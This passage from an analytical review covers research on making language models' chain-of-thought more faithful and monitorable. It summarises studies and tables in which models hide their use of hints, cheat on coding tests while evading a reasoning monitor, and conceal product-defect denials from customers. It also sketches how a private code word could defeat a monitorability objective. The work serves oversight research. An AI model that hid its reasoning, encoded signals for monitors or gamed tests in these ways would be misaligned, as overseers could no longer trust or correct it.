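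The most convincing result comes from Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong hints. The version trained with the CoT gradient followed the hints about as often as the version with ordinary training, and was just as accurate on problems without hints. But as ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With the CoT gradient, explicit mentions held steady, and the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the chains of thought that led to that value as the answer.

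Even with the direct connections blocked, the activations at the chain-of-thought positions can carry information from the prompt that the text never states, because the network computes them with access to the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues' filler experiments suggest that some models can already compute this way.

### Training on altered steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used supervised fine-tuning to make models rely on their steps. They replace one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and let the model continue. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer $a$:

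$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

Here $r$ is the original reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ is the version with step $i$ replaced and everything after it rewritten. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The model trains on what it wrote after the altered step, but only if the score is between 0.5 and 8, with more weight on higher scores. When the score was below 0.5, the model had usually ignored or corrected the change, and when it was above 8, the text was usually incoherent.

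| Model | School maths: average score | Accuracy | StrategyQA: average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Mistral's nine-point drop on school maths, where the two margins of error don't overlap.

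The left-hand figures apparently come from models fine-tuned on final answers alone. Lobo and colleagues found that such training can itself make a model rely less on its reasoning, so part of the gain may reflect a decline in the comparison models. The selection rule also drops the cases in which the model identified the irrelevant fact and recovered, so training teaches the model to follow a bad step. In a coding agent, this would make the reasoning more influential but the code worse. Many of the training examples also pair the correct answer with reasoning that has just gone off course, which should teach the model to disregard the text, yet the scores rose.

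Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, looked at dependence between steps. A language model first maps which earlier steps each step logically needs. In a written sum, the tens line needs the carry but not a remark about rounding. Fine-tuning then maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(\text{text} \mid \text{all earlier steps}) + \alpha \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{needed steps only}),$$

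which rewards the network for predicting each step from the steps that support it. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that goes beyond this support.

For Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, the score rose from 17.3% before training to 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, and to 19.7% with the new faithfulness objective. When Liu and colleagues also deleted steps that didn't lead to the answer, the score was 18.3%, still above the untuned model's. Accuracy rose by about three points in every version. They call the improvement from the faithfulness objective relatively modest, but this result shows no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, since the two scores differ by 0.1 points, well within the standard error of 0.6.

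### Reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward text that other models can follow. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes its reasoning and an answer. Software cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three "listener" models each continue from every cut. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, for a maximum of nine points.

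This reward alone made the speaker less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't help, because the two rewards largely cancelled each other out. They therefore trained for correctness separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the answer tokens only, and merged the result into the speaker. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The last two columns are versions of Lanham and colleagues' area-over-the-curve scores.

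| Version of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Mentions a hint that changed its answer | Score, text cut short | Score, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Reward for listeners' agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
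| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

REMUL produced small gains on every measure. One benchmark has only 120 questions, and the hint column includes only questions where the hint changed the answer, so the differences on single benchmarks mean little. Using one randomly chosen listener at a time removed most of the benefit, and using three copies of the speaker as listeners worked less well than using three different models.

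The listeners also see the question, so they may reach the speaker's answer by solving the problem themselves. The speaker could earn nine points even more easily by stating its answer in the first few lines. If it had learned to do this, cutting the text short should have changed its answer less often, lowering the score in the fourth column. That score instead rose on three of the four benchmarks and hardly changed on the other.

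### Rewarding mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the coding agent hard-codes the expected answer in half of its attempts and repairs the function in the other half. Someone who hasn't read the chain of thought faces 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the agent writes the same generic diagnosis every time, reading it leaves that uncertainty unchanged, and the mutual information is 0. If the agent always states its plan, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it states its real plan 80% of the time and the other plan 20% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

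$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

which makes the mutual information 0.28 bits.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward this quantity directly, in a separate stage after normal training. They use no labels for good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model gets no particular monitor to learn to evade. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_i$, each with an output $o_i$. The reward compares how probable an output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all $n$:

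$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right].$$

Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.225, so the bracket is $\log(0.6/0.225) \approx 0.98$. If all four chains of thought made the output equally probable, the bracket would be 0. Dividing the bracket by the output's length $|o_i|$ gives the reward. Rewards in roughly the top quarter of each group all count the same, which directs training at the least informative reasoning.

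The agent could satisfy this objective with a private code, beginning with "Okay" when it was going to hard-code the answer and "Right" when it wasn't. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given prompt and chain of thought. If "Okay" didn't lead to hard-coding before training, the penalty applies if it starts to. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, showed that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract the information or may judge it badly. Reasoning that drafts the whole output word for word would also score highly without giving any reason for that output.

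### Repairing damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training. They had trained one of these, gpt-oss-120b, to reason more briefly, which lowered a language-model judge's rating for legibility and coverage on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the savings in tokens. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 24% on AIME. In the abstract, they describe recovering most or all of the lost monitorability, which overstates the MMLU-Pro and AIME results.

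The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor of its reasoning:

| Version | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, about 69% of the programs were neither cheats nor correct, so the model had raised its score partly by no longer writing working code. With the penalty, nearly half of the programs were correct.

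Cheating fell sharply, although the objective contains nothing about honesty. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In "revelation", the model behaves as before and reports the behaviour in its text. In "replacement", it reasons differently and so behaves differently. They had one version of the model write code from the other version's reasoning, and found that replacement explains most of the rise in correct programs.

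Replacement makes the monitoring figures harder to interpret, because the cheating that remains after training differs from the cheating before it. If training removed only the well-hidden cases, the monitor would catch a larger share of the rest even though no description had improved. By a rough calculation from the table, the monitor caught about 1.2 cheats per 100 attempts before the repair (1.4% of 86.3) and about 9.9 afterwards, so the model must have produced more openly described cheats than before.

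The same calculation is less favourable for the third model, a gpt-oss-120b that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to hide its reasons. After training, its denial rate for defective products fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Per 100 conversations about defective products, the monitor caught 22.0 denials before training and 22.8 after, while the number it missed fell from about 34 to 2. The model may have stopped making the denials it used to conceal without becoming more open about the others. This helps customers, but it is weak evidence that the text had become a better report of the same behaviour.

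The training also made the reasoning longer. On moral dilemmas, an undamaged gpt-oss-20b's reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 61. Anwar and colleagues used a version of Du and colleagues' resampling test and found at least one consequential passage in 18% of the responses, up from 15%, but the margins of error overlap heavily. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in controllability after accounting for length.

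### Training a model to disclose

A more direct approach is to train models for self-consistency, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) advocate in *Position*. They treat truthful self-description as one case of it. Training normally scores each response alone, but whether an explanation is true depends on how the model behaves on other inputs. They therefore propose a function $\phi$ that compares several responses and equals 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't.

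Suppose the coding agent writes that it made an edit because of a comment in the test file. Researchers can delete the comment and run the agent again. If the edit changes, the explanation fits the behaviour and $\phi = 0$; otherwise, $\phi = -1$. An agent whose explanations pass 70% of such tests averages −0.3, and training pushes the average towards 0.

The evidence can also come from activations. A network that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" may output "Italy" if researchers replace some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The model has to predict the effect of such a replacement, and researchers run the experiment to check its answer against the computation rather than a reader's impression. Pres and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by Li and others to train models this way. But answering questions about a computation is a different task from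 writing a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Haiku could learn to describe its two paths for 36 + 59 and still write about carrying the one whenever it worked through a sum.

Other projects focus on misbehaviour. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and others trained models to admit in their reasoning that they were exploiting a flawed reward. OpenAI's "confessions" (December 2025) are separate reports in which a model describes its own conduct.

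If training for admissions scores only the cases where a hint influenced the answer, a model could get a perfect score by writing "the hint influenced my answer" every time. The scoring would also have to include cases where the hint made no difference, and count an admission there as an error. Pres and colleagues warn of similar degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with the usual rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model may drift. They also cite evidence that consistency training can make flattery worse in models built to test it.

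### Does a better score mean a better report?

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the proxy objection directly in their REMUL experiments by rewarding Qwen3-14B for mentioning hints (last row of the table above). The trained model mentioned hints 12.5 points more often than the untrained model, but both its intervention scores were lower, and its accuracy dropped by five points. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that this training treats one symptom. The results show that a large gain on one measure of faithfulness can come with losses on the others, though they don't show that the new mentions were false.

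The other studies vary in how far their checks are from what they trained:

| Study | What training encourages | Check that was not a training target | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | less direct influence of the prompt | mentions of wrong hints after training without hints | steady, where ordinary training made them rarer | unchanged on mathematics |
| Swaroop and colleagues | reasoning that follows from altered steps | cutting the text short | larger effect in all nine comparisons | mostly unchanged, one clear drop |
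| Liu and colleagues | steps that follow from their logical support | none beyond their own score | little change | slightly higher |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | text that listeners can finish | hints, cut text, inserted mistakes | small gains | slightly higher |
| Anwar and colleagues | mutual information | separate monitors, resampling, a probe | better monitoring, little change in resampling | higher on programming tests |

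Swaroop and colleagues' check is similar to their training score, since both measure how an answer changes when the text is damaged. Jia and colleagues' hint test differs more from their training objective, so it is stronger evidence that the effect of training carries over to other measures.

Two of the studies also examined the network's internals. Jia and colleagues measured how much the answer changes when the vectors of the prompt and of the chain of thought are altered slightly. After training with the CoT gradient on mathematics, the prompt accounted for a smaller share of this sensitivity and the chain of thought for a larger one. This supports the claim that the answer depends more on the chain-of-thought tokens after training, but it doesn't show that those tokens mean what they appear to mean.

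Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on three sets of harmful requests. They stopped its reasoning at various points and tried to predict whether the response would be safe, using either the text or a linear probe on the last token's activations. The table gives balanced accuracy for the probe and the better of two text monitors:

| Requests | Text monitor | Probe |
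|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Both the monitor and the probe improved, so the training changed the computation as well as the text that describes it. If it had only made the text reflect more of what the activations already contained, only the monitor would have improved. The probe's lead over the monitor shrank by about two points on the first two sets and hardly at all on the third.

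Predicting the same outcome is also a much weaker form of agreement than describing the same steps. To test for the stronger form, researchers could trace a model's computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine problem. They would do this before and after such training and check whether the steps the model writes down are more often the steps it carries out. None of the five studies reports such an experiment.
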